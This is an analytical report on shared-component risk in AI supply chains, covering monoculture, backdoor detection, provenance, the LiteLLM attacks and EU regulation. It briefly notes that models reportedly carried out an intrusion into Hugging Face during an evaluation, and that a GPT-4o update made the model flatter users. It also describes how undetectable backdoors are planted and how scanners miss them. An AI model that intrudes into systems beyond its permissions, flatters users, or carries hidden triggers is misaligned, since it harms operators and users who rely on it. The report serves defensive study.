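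The loss is often small. It was about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and it never occurs under some assumptions about ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture, or widespread reliance on one system, does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market.

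Kim and colleagues had language models rank real résumés for simulated employers. Among the employers that used language models, those that all used the same one made the worst hires. Employers made the best hires when they used the latest models from several developers. These models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their higher accuracy outweighed this disadvantage.

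If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none, although some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a simulation where each employer had one job to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model. The strongest applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

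### The argument over a single operating system

Security experts had a similar debate about Microsoft Windows two decades ago. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Windows was a danger to society. Windows then had more than 90% of the consumer market, so malicious programs could spread quickly between computers without having to adapt. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but an attack that disables the main computers can also disable identical spares. The paper called for governments to help break the Windows monoculture.

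Popularity also attracts attackers. Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra danger to users of common products the "monoculture penalty".

Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (2003) that variety is expensive. Airlines standardise their aircraft to save on maintenance, even though a design fault could ground a whole fleet.

By 2010 Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, also saw flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system had different settings and protections. He added that one system secured by experts is safer than two run by people with less expertise, and that an organisation with two systems is exposed to the flaws in both.

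Society can benefit from variety between organisations even when each organisation does best to standardise internally. If half of all organisations used one system and half used another, each would have only one set of flaws to worry about, and no single flaw could stop them all.

A shared component can also get more testing, and its developers need to write each fix only once, as happened with the web library Starlette. But even widely used components may not be inspected carefully. For example, the Hydra flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo framework went unreported for about five years.

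*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) proposed a compromise in which everyone uses the same software but each copy is automatically varied. For example, each copy could store its data in different places in memory, so that an attack designed for one fails on another. The defence against inherited jailbreaks applies a similar idea to AI by secretly rearranging a base model's weights before fine-tuning.

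### One component or many?

Suppose 1,000 systems have separate components, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, 10 systems fail each year, and a year with more than 25 failures occurs less than once in 50,000 years. Now suppose all the systems switch to the same shared component, which has a 0.2% chance of failing in a given year. The average falls to 2 failures a year, but each year there is a 0.2% chance that all 1,000 systems fail together.

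If every failure does the same amount of harm, the shared component is five times better. This assumption fits cases where the harm from one failure doesn't depend on how many other systems fail, such as a spoiled document that its owner has to rewrite. The shared component loses its advantage if 1,000 simultaneous failures do more than five times as much harm as 1,000 separate ones. If a disaster occurs only when more than 25 systems fail, for example because patients then have nowhere else to go, separate components are much safer.

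Repairs can easily cross the fivefold threshold. The next table assumes, as in the opening section, that specialists can restore 20 systems a day. It also includes two compromises, in which the systems are split equally among a few shared components that fail independently.

| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance that all 1,000 fail | Average downtime a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 components, each with a 1% chance of failing | 10 | almost zero | about 10 system-days |
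| One component, 0.2% | 2 | 0.2% | 51 system-days |
| Two components, 0.2% each | 2 | 0.0004% | 26 system-days |
| Ten components, 0.2% each | 2 | almost zero | 6 system-days |

In this example, ten well-made components do better than either one shared component or 1,000 separate ones. Schneier wrote that two varieties are "little better than one", but here two halve the downtime and make a total collapse far less likely. His doubt is more convincing if one attacker can break both. Ten components also need ten capable teams. If dividing the work among more teams raised each component's chance of failure above about 0.33%, there would be more downtime than with 1,000 separate components.

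Using different components helps most when a failure depends on a particular piece of code. For example, the malware in LiteLLM could not run at an organisation that never installed the library. Switching to another company's model gives less protection against factual errors, because models from different companies often make the same ones.

Models sold under different brands may also share a component. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. By the same measure, two Llama models known to be related agreed 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models, and matching answers alone do not prove a common origin. But a customer who used one model to check the other would have caught almost none of the errors on those questions.

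## Why are shared flaws hard to detect?

Comparing two models' outputs will not expose a flaw they share, so owners need other methods, such as inspecting a component, running detection tools on it, or looking for patterns in failures. Inspection works much better for source code than for models, and the tools make many mistakes. The patterns may be visible only to someone who can compare failures across many organisations.

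### What inspection cannot settle

A programmer can read a library's source code and find a line that sends passwords to a stranger. A model's weights are only numbers, so the file contains no line such as "agree with the user when this phrase appears". The owner can test the model, but the tests are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger.

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus name four properties that ordinary software can have and AI systems mostly lack. The first is verifiability, meaning users can check a component without trusting its producer. Users can often rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and compare the result with the published file. But training a model twice gives different weights, partly because computers add long lists of numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. A second training run of the Swiss model Apertus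 would not match the published weights whether or not an intruder had tampered with the first, so a mismatch would not reveal tampering. A fingerprint of the file shows only that nobody has changed it since publication.

Versioning lets an owner record a working combination of components and return to it. Package managers do this for libraries, but they don't track subtler connections. For example, a search tool may use a small model to turn documents into lists of numbers. If someone updates the model without converting the documents again, the tool still returns results, but they are less relevant. Customers of closed models may have no earlier version to return to. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

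Observability means that an owner can notice a change in a system's behaviour and trace it to a cause. Suppose a company's question-answering tool gets worse over two weeks, while engineers rebuild its document index, tighten a filter and edit its instructions. The company monitors speed and error messages, and both look normal. To find the cause, it would need a record of which version of each component produced each answer.

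Traceability means that someone can list everything that went into a component and everything made from it. LAION could not do this when it withdrew its image dataset. Merged models are harder to trace because each is made from several others, and compressed copies often keep the original model's name even though their weights differ.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better inspection tools would not solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could return a classifier that passes every accuracy test, then sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

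Let h be an honestly trained classifier that answers +1 or −1, and let h̃ be the dishonest version. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key. With it, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector D is about equally likely to raise an alarm for either classifier:

|P[D(h) = alarm] − P[D(h̃) = alarm]| ≈ 0

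A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The difference must shrink extremely fast as the secret key gets longer, though it need not be exactly zero.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and testers who can only send inputs and read answers cannot detect it. The backdoor uses a hidden check for a valid signature in the input. To find even one input that the original and backdoored classifiers treat differently, a tester would in effect have to forge a signature. This result does not rule out detection by someone who can inspect the classifier itself.

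The other result covers detectors that have the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. This proof applies to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids.

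The theorem does not show that all backdoors are undetectable, and the second result does not cover today's language models. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted with poisoned data probably leave traces that statistical tests can find. But a clean test result cannot prove that a model from an untrusted trainer is safe, since the trainer may have used a method the test cannot detect.

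Customers could instead ask for proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers the customers supplied. Such proofs take much more computing than the training alone, and they don't help customers who rely on the trainer to choose the procedure. Customers could also add random noise to each input, which can disrupt a backdoor if they know roughly how much an attacker would alter the input, but too much noise makes the model useless for unaltered inputs. The signature-based backdoors can survive a little extra training, so customers can't depend on it to remove them.

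### What file scanners miss

File scanners search for code that could run when someone loads a model. The simplest ones read the instructions in a pickle file without running them, and check the functions named there against a list of dangerous or permitted ones. Hugging Face uses a scanner of this kind called PickleScan. Its main difficulty is that the same function may be harmless in one file and dangerous in another.

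*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", but all 21 were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that need a function attackers can also use. The scanner PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files (25.4%), most of them files for which Hugging Face had no scan result.

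In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared several tools on a collection from *PickleBall* (2025), which had 84 files labelled malicious and 252 labelled harmless. Their own tool, ModelShield, runs each model in isolation and records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
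|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Lists of dangerous and permitted functions | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | List of dangerous functions and other patterns | 2 | 91 |
| PickleBall | Loads only functions that the model's library needs | 0 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and observes its effects | 37 | 0 |

Most of the 37 files that ModelShield missed did nothing harmful in testing. The code in 23 of them ran harmlessly, usually just printing a message. Nine others needed software or an operating system that the test computer lacked. One had no malicious code at all, a conclusion Qin and colleagues reached independently. A scanner's error rate therefore depends partly on whether researchers count a harmless demonstration as an attack.

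The list-based scanners did worse on recent uploads. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in the spring of 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious. ModelScan detected 29% of these, PickleScan 56% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield, because any malicious model it missed would not be among the 41. Ali and Case classed two of the 41 as real malware. One had been on the hub for three days and had been downloaded 108 times when ModelShield detected it.

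DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, traces what a pickle file would do with each suspicious function, then uses a language model to assess whether that makes sense for loading a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The researchers assembled the collection themselves, so other files may be harder to classify. On a hub with 100,000 files, 40 of them malicious, a scanner this accurate would catch all 40 but also raise about 700 false alarms, each of which someone would have to check.

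### Searching for backdoors in the weights

A file scanner cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the file contains no unusual code. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a programme on this problem in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches the programme produced. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when similar models are available for comparison, but in large models these patterns become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful but needs far more computing power.

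Methods that worked for images often failed for language, and Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models. The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures showed them together. A detector may therefore flag an accidental weakness instead of an attack.

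Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the search for triggers in language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. Their scanner prompts a model to produce text under 510 different settings and collects phrases that recur. It then scores each phrase on three signs:

- The model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
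- The model's answers become more predictable.
- The answers differ from those it would normally give.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten most suspicious phrases to ordinary prompts and measures how the model's answers change. It does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate a backdoor.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found 83% of the backdoors, while two earlier detectors found 77% and 42%.

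The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The researchers also planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and they used a different score for each of the two kinds of bad behaviour, so detecting a third kind might require another score.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers of closed models cannot use it, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A later experiment suggests that some backdoors show up less in a model's outputs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter produced 512 random outputs,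 and only one had anything to do with it. The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step.

When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, the owner can easily check the alarm by trying the phrase that comes with it. A clean result is much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor, especially one unlike the two kinds the researchers tested.

### Testing a model's ancestry

After someone finds a flaw in a base model, they still have to identify the models derived from it. Most models on Hugging Face have no tag naming their base model, so researchers have developed tests that infer a model's ancestry from the model itself.

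Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, needed only the models' answers. They gave a suspected parent f and a suspected child g the same T random prompts and measured how often both chose the same next word or piece of a word:

μ = (number of prompts with the same choice) / T

Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the researchers also compared g with a group of unrelated models. They concluded that g came from f only if μ was significantly higher than g's agreement with every model in the group. In tests on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parent-child pairs the method identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true pairs.

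At those rates, an investigator looking for 100 derivatives of a flawed model would miss 10 to 20 of them. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship between models, and similar training data can make unrelated models look related. The share of correct matches could also be lower across a whole hub, where unrelated pairs far outnumber related ones.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) used model weights to distinguish fine-tuned and compressed descendants from models that had learned by copying another model's outputs. This helps trace weights, but models that learn from another model's outputs can also acquire its flaws, and the test would not list them as descendants. The paper also warns that a match does not prove a model's origin without other evidence, such as release records.

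Earlier methods also gave no guarantee about their error rates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a method that returns a set of a model's likely relatives. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the set included them 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The experiments went back at most three generations, whereas some family trees on Hugging Face have nearly 40.

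### Bills of materials

Investigators would not have to infer what an AI system was built from if developers recorded it. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their licences. An AI bill of materials adds the model's identity, base model, training datasets, intended use, test results and known limitations. A company with complete lists could search them for a flawed component as soon as someone announced the flaw.

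In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. All the documents had the fields that the format requires, but those fields cover little more than the model's identity. The documents often lacked information about limitations, safety risks and environmental effects, so a valid bill of materials can leave out much of what an investigator needs.

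It is unclear how many organisations keep such lists. Erfan and colleagues generated theirs from public information, so their results show what a list could contain, but not how often anyone makes one. In the open-source projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied, references to models were scattered across code, settings files and instructions, and were often inconsistent, which suggests that many developers would have trouble writing a list.

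Even a carefully kept list has gaps:

- It usually names packages, so it would not show that SGLang's developers had adapted a file from vLLM.
- It repeats what the model's developer declared, so an undeclared base model stays hidden.
- It may name a closed model correctly but miss a change that the provider makes behind the same name.

Some tools create and sign the list automatically during training, so developers can't forget to include a dataset. But as with LiteLLM's signed release, a signature doesn't prove that the process behind it was sound.

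### When each owner sees one odd event

A bill of materials describes only one system, so someone has to combine reports from many owners to discover that hundreds of failures have the same cause.

Suppose 500 clinics use products built on the same base model, and each records an average of two odd answers a month. A flaw in the model then raises that average to 2.5. If the reports are independent, a monthly count normally varies by about the square root of its average. The increase is hard to notice at one clinic, where the count varies by about 1.4 anyway. It is much easier to notice in the combined total, which rises from 1,000 to 1,250 and normally varies by only about 32.

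In general, if n clinics each have b ordinary reports and s extra ones, the size of the increase relative to normal variation is:

ns / √(nb) = s√(n/b)

This is 0.35 for one clinic and 7.9 for 500. It would take about 72 clinics to reach 3, a level that chance rarely produces.

The calculation depends on knowing which clinics share the model. If the 500 were mixed with 4,500 others, the total would rise from 10,000 to 10,250 reports, an increase of only 2.5 times the normal variation. Someone tracking 100 kinds of problem would see an increase that large by chance about every other month. Records of shared components are useful even before anyone has identified a flaw, because they show which reports to combine.

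Real reports would be harder to combine. The clinics use products with different names, describe problems in different ways and may not report them at all. The developer of a downloaded model does not normally see users' questions or the model's answers. The provider of a closed model is better placed to spot flaws, since every request passes through its servers, but it may not learn when a doctor later finds an answer wrong.

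Wide use can also make detection easier. If each user has a 0.1% chance of recognising a flaw, the chance that at least one of 3,000 users does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Having more users helps with flaws that one person can identify alone, as a developer did in the March attack on LiteLLM. A slight increase in wrong answers is much harder for one person to notice.

### The same fault in two places

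Suppose an AI medical assistant recommends the wrong dose of a drug. The error might come from an outdated dosing table that one hospital loaded into its own copy, or from the base model, which several companies have built into their products.

| Observer | Fault in one hospital's settings | Fault in the shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Colleagues at other hospitals get a different answer | Colleagues at other hospitals get the same wrong answer |
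| The hospital's technical staff | A record of a recent change | No recent change, and normal speed and error messages |
| Staff who check with a second product | The products usually disagree | The products may agree if they share the base model |
| The product's supplier | One complaint, which its staff cannot reproduce on their own copy | A few complaints, which its staff can reproduce |
| Suppliers of other products | No complaints | A few complaints about their own products |
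| The base model's developer | No sign of a problem | No sign of a problem unless a supplier investigates and reports it |

If a change to the hospital's settings caused the fault, the hospital has most of the evidence it needs and can fix the fault by restoring the old settings. If the fault came from the base model, the best evidence is that the supplier can reproduce the error, but the supplier may blame the fine-tuning. To check whether it is right, its staff would have to put the same question to the original base model. If the supplier bought the fine-tuned model from another company, they may not know which base model to test.

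## Why does an upstream fix not reach every user, and who must act?

Once someone traces a fault to a shared component, its developer can often publish a correction within days. The correction protects only the people who install it, and it can't undo harm already done. The amount of work left depends on the kind of component.

### What a fix leaves behind

| Component | What its developer can do | What remains |
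|---|---|---|
| Library | Publish a repaired version and withdraw the bad one | Old copies still in use, and stolen passwords |
| Downloaded model | Publish new weights | Old copies, and models fine-tuned from them |
| Dataset | Correct or withdraw it | Models already trained on it |
| Hosted model | Change it for every customer at once | Decisions people made using the faulty version |

A library is the easiest downloaded component to repair, because installing a new version may take only a few minutes. Malware makes the repair harder. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, describes a file in LiteLLM's October release that started the malware whenever any Python program ran. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* therefore tells users to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version. The usual installer, pip, is itself a Python program, so running it first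 could start the malware again.

Passwords and keys that malware has copied still work after the computer is cleaned, so the owner has to replace each one at the service that issued it. The October malware looked for keys to cloud accounts, passwords saved in browsers and the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. A key the owner forgets to replace may keep working for months.

Nobody can recall downloaded weights. Suppose the developers of Apertus, the Swiss base model, found a backdoor in it and released a clean version. EPFL would have to fine-tune the new version on its medical data and repeat its tests, and then every company that had built on EPFL's model would have to do the same. If each step took three months, a product three steps from Apertus would get the fix after nine months. Someone who had trained an adapter could try it on the new base, but it might work badly because it was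 fitted to the old one.

Withdrawing a dataset has even less effect on existing systems. When LAION took down its image links, models already trained on the linked images did not change. Their developers could retrain them on corrected data, at roughly the original cost, or try to remove the influence of particular examples, which costs less but is hard to verify.

The provider of a hosted model can repair it for everyone in hours, but a mistake can spread just as quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began restoring the previous version three days later. Both changes reached users without their choosing or installing anything.

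### The 36-hour attack on LiteLLM

A flaw in LiteLLM's database code, published in April 2026, lets us compare the speed of repairs with the speed of attacks. A LiteLLM gateway receives a key with each request and looks it up in a database. Clark (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-42208* that the affected versions pasted the key's text into the database query. An attacker could send a false key containing a quotation mark, which ended the text early, followed by commands for the database to run. The gateway ran the query before deciding whether to accept the sender, so the attacker didn't need a valid key. The repaired version passes the key separately from the query, so the database treats it only as data.

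| Time (UTC) | Event | Time left before the first observed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 19 April | LiteLLM releases the repaired version, 1.83.7 | 6 to 7 days |
| Monday 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM posts an advisory in its own repository | 5 days 7 hours |
| Friday 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub adds the advisory to its global database | 36 hours |
| Sunday 26 April, 04:24 | The security company Sysdig observes an attack | |

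The release date comes from Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208*, and the other times from Clark, who leads threat research at Sysdig. The widely quoted 36 hours are counted from when GitHub added the advisory to its global database, which many automatic alert tools read. Users who relied on those tools had from Friday afternoon to early Sunday to respond, while those who followed LiteLLM's own announcements had more than five days. Faster indexing could have given the first group nearly four more days without an earlier fix.

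The attacker tried to read the three tables most likely to hold secrets: LiteLLM's own keys, the provider keys and the gateway's settings. When a lower-case table name returned nothing, the attacker tried again with the exact capitalisation in LiteLLM's code. Clark infers that the attacker had studied the code or had help from a language model. The 36 hours is the time to the first attempt that Sysdig observed, and others may have attacked earlier. Sysdig saw no later use of stolen keys, so the theft is unconfirmed.

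In an SC Media article, Clark says attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 but now take hours. Hanah-Marie Darley of the security company Geordie AI replies that such speed is not new, and that attackers have become more precise. One attack is not enough evidence to decide which of them is right, but a monthly update schedule would have been too slow in either case. LiteLLM's developers also offered users who could not update immediately a settings change that blocked the attack.

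### How quickly do users update?

Data on how quickly AI projects install fixes are scarce, but LiteLLM's later history suggests that some users are slow. Version 1.83.7, released in April, also fixed the flaw in LiteLLM's preview feature. If the intruders in the August break-in that Microsoft investigated used that flaw, the gateway's owner had probably left it unpatched for months.

Organisations are also slow to repair software in general. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security, reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to repair flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed as exploited, and 621 days to repair other flaws. These figures are not specific to AI software, which may change faster. An organisation that took 174 days to repair the April flaw would have finished in October.

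Transitive dependencies add further delay. Suppose an agent framework accepts only LiteLLM versions below 1.83 because its developers have not tested later ones. A user who wants a fix from a later version must wait for the framework's developers to approve it, or override their limit and risk breaking the program. If the framework is part of a commercial product, the user may also have to wait for the supplier. These delays add up even if each developer responds within a reasonable time.

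### Pinning blocks bad updates and good ones

Pinning a project to an exact version of a component protects it from malicious updates but also blocks fixes. After the March attack, VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* advised readers to pin LiteLLM to version 1.82.6, or to a later version that the developers had verified. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but it did contain the database flaw that became public in April, as did 1.83.0, the clean release that LiteLLM published on 30 March. Users who followed the advice in March and didn't update the pin were open to attack a month later.

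A loose version label such as "main-stable" offers less protection than its name may suggest, because it points to whichever image LiteLLM's release process most recently gave that label. According to Cornelißen, both "main-stable" and "latest" pointed to tampered Docker images during the October attack, so a company that chose "main-stable", perhaps to be cautious, could still have received one.

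A waiting period is a compromise. Let w be how long a user waits before installing a new version, D how long a malicious version remains available, A the time from a repair's release to the first attack, and u the time the user needs to test and install an update. To avoid both dangers, the user needs:

D < w < A − u

The community discovered LiteLLM's two malicious releases in less than two hours, while attackers took six to seven days to exploit the flaw repaired in April. Waiting one day before installing new releases would therefore have avoided the malicious ones and left about five days to install the repair, but waiting a week would have left almost no time. If attackers exploit a repaired flaw before the community can discover a typical malicious release, no single waiting period will protect users from both.

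Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* recommends combining a waiting period with audits that flag known vulnerable versions. A user could then wait before installing ordinary updates but install urgent repairs at once. However, an attacker who controls a project's releases could describe malware as an urgent repair, so an alert from someone outside the project would be better grounds for skipping the wait. Even so, an audit that relied on GitHub's global database would have missed the April flaw for the first five days after the repair.

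### Who pays for security?

Maintainers pay much of the cost of securing a shared component, while its users suffer most of the losses if it fails. Suppose an annual audit of a library costs $60,000 and would save each of 3,000 organisations $100. Together they would save $300,000, but no single organisation would spend $60,000 to save $100. Each would prefer the others to pay, and the maintainers cannot easily charge for a library they give away. Open-source licences also normally disclaim liability, so maintainers don't owe their users compensation for a breach.

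Downstream organisations face a similar problem. Suppose updating promptly costs a company c per year and lowers its yearly chance of a break-in by q. A break-in costs the company L and everyone else E. Updating promptly saves the company money if qL > c, but it benefits society if q(L + E) > c.

For example, if installing updates promptly costs a company $5,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a break-in by one percentage point, a company that would lose $200,000 in a break-in saves $2,000 a year on average. If its customers and suppliers would lose another $600,000, the total saving is $8,000. The company has a financial reason to update slowly, even though the group would be better off if it updated promptly. Contracts can make a company pay for harm to its own customers, but can't easily make it pay for harm to people and companies further along the chain that it has no contract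 with.

When another company adopts a popular library, it concentrates risk further by making the library a slightly more attractive target and a future failure slightly larger. The company's own costs reflect neither effect. Users who wait before installing new versions also benefit from other people's checks without contributing to them. If everyone waited a day, the community would need scanners and paid researchers to find problems.

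In *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments*, Lasota treats the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as a response to such market failures. The Act places duties on whoever sells a product, since sellers have income to pay for security.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Act covers software and hardware that people can connect to a device or network. Most of its requirements take effect on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively using. Severe incidents include any that have led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

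According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a reportable vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For an incident, it is due one month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer reports through a single website to a national response team, which passes the reports to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what happened and what they can do. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team may tell them instead.

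Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Open-source software falls under these rules only if someone supplies it as part of a business. A volunteer who publishes a free library and earns nothing from it is not a manufacturer. The Act sets lighter duties for open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. According to the European Commission, stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but they cannot be fined. Their reporting duty starts on 11 December 2027, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

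A company that offers both a free and a paid edition has different duties for each. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance, adopted by the Commission in July, that treats the company as a manufacturer of the paid edition but only a steward of the free one. Software that runs on the provider's own servers usually falls outside the Act, so most hosted models probably do too. A site like PyPI does not become responsible under the Act for other people's packages just by hosting them.

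From December 2027, manufacturers must also check the components they build into their products, including free ones, and report any vulnerability they find to the component's maintainer. They will have to support most products for at least five years. These duties would give companies that profit from a free library a reason to help maintain it. Medical devices are exempt because separate EU laws cover their security, so a clinical product based on EPFL's model might not fall under the Act.

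One provision directly addresses shared exposure by letting national authorities ask manufacturers for their software bills of materials. The authorities can combine these, without naming the manufacturers, to assess which components the EU as a whole depends on. The assessment could reveal a little-known package that thousands of products contain. It would miss free software that organisations install for their own use, and bills of materials often omit details of the models inside a product.

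### Would the Act have covered the cases of 2026?

| Event | Date | Reporting duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious LiteLLM releases | March | Not yet in force |
| Attack on LiteLLM's database flaw | April | Not yet in force |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | July | Not yet in force |
| Second malicious LiteLLM release | October | In force for manufacturers, but not for stewards |

Only the October attack came after the reporting duty began. It reached users of LiteLLM's free edition but did not affect businesses that used the separate enterprise registry. Under the Commission's guidance, the company would be a steward of the free edition and would not have to report until December 2027.

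The paid edition makes this less certain. The duty to report covers incidents that could have put malicious code into a product, even if they did not. If LiteLLM sells the paid edition in the EU and the attacker could have used the owner's stolen token to alter it, the company may have had to report the incident. Any other manufacturer whose product in the EU included the tampered version would have had a clearer duty to report.

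A report to the authorities would probably have come too late to prevent the first thefts. An early warning would have been due a day after LiteLLM learned of the attack, and by then the attacker was already testing stolen passwords. LiteLLM's prompt public warning was more useful to people who had installed the release. Official reports might have been more useful to manufacturers further downstream, who may not have known that their products contained LiteLLM.

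There is no good evidence yet that the Act reduces harm, because the reporting duty is less than three months old. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, must deliver its first report on trends in the notifications by September 2028. A count of notifications would show whether manufacturers comply, but to judge the effect on harm, the authorities would also need to know whether users updated sooner.

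### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act deals with models rather than ordinary libraries. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep up-to-date documentation and give it to developers who want to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do, and include details such as its architecture, licence, the form of its inputs and outputs, and where its training data came from.

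The documentation required by Article 53 of the EU AI Act would help a downstream developer choose and test a model. But the article sets no deadline for warning developers about a newly discovered flaw, and it doesn't require the provider to find versions of its model that other people have fine-tuned. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from supplying the documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training data, which could help investigators trace a bad dataset.

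Systemic risk has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in economics. It refers to large-scale harm linked specifically to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the largest Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The small search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is even further below it, though it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in July 2026. The Commission can consider the number of users when it decides whether to put a model in the category, but wide use alone is not enough. A component could therefore expose thousands of systems to the same flaw without posing a systemic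 risk as the AI Act defines it.

Providers of models in the category must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties would not have applied to LiteLLM, because it is a library and not a model. It is less clear whether they cover the intrusion into Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models carried it out during an internal evaluation and the AI Act's duties mainly concern models that a company has placed on the EU market.

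The EU's new product liability directive may give manufacturers a stronger incentive to supply security updates. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving it was careless, and a missing security update can count as a defect. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, so a company could not use it to recover the cost of stolen provider keys.

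### The position in the United States

The United States has no general law that makes software manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. Under a 2022 law, CIRCIA, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours once the agency's rules take effect. That duty falls on the organisation attacked, not on the supplier of the component the attacker exploited.

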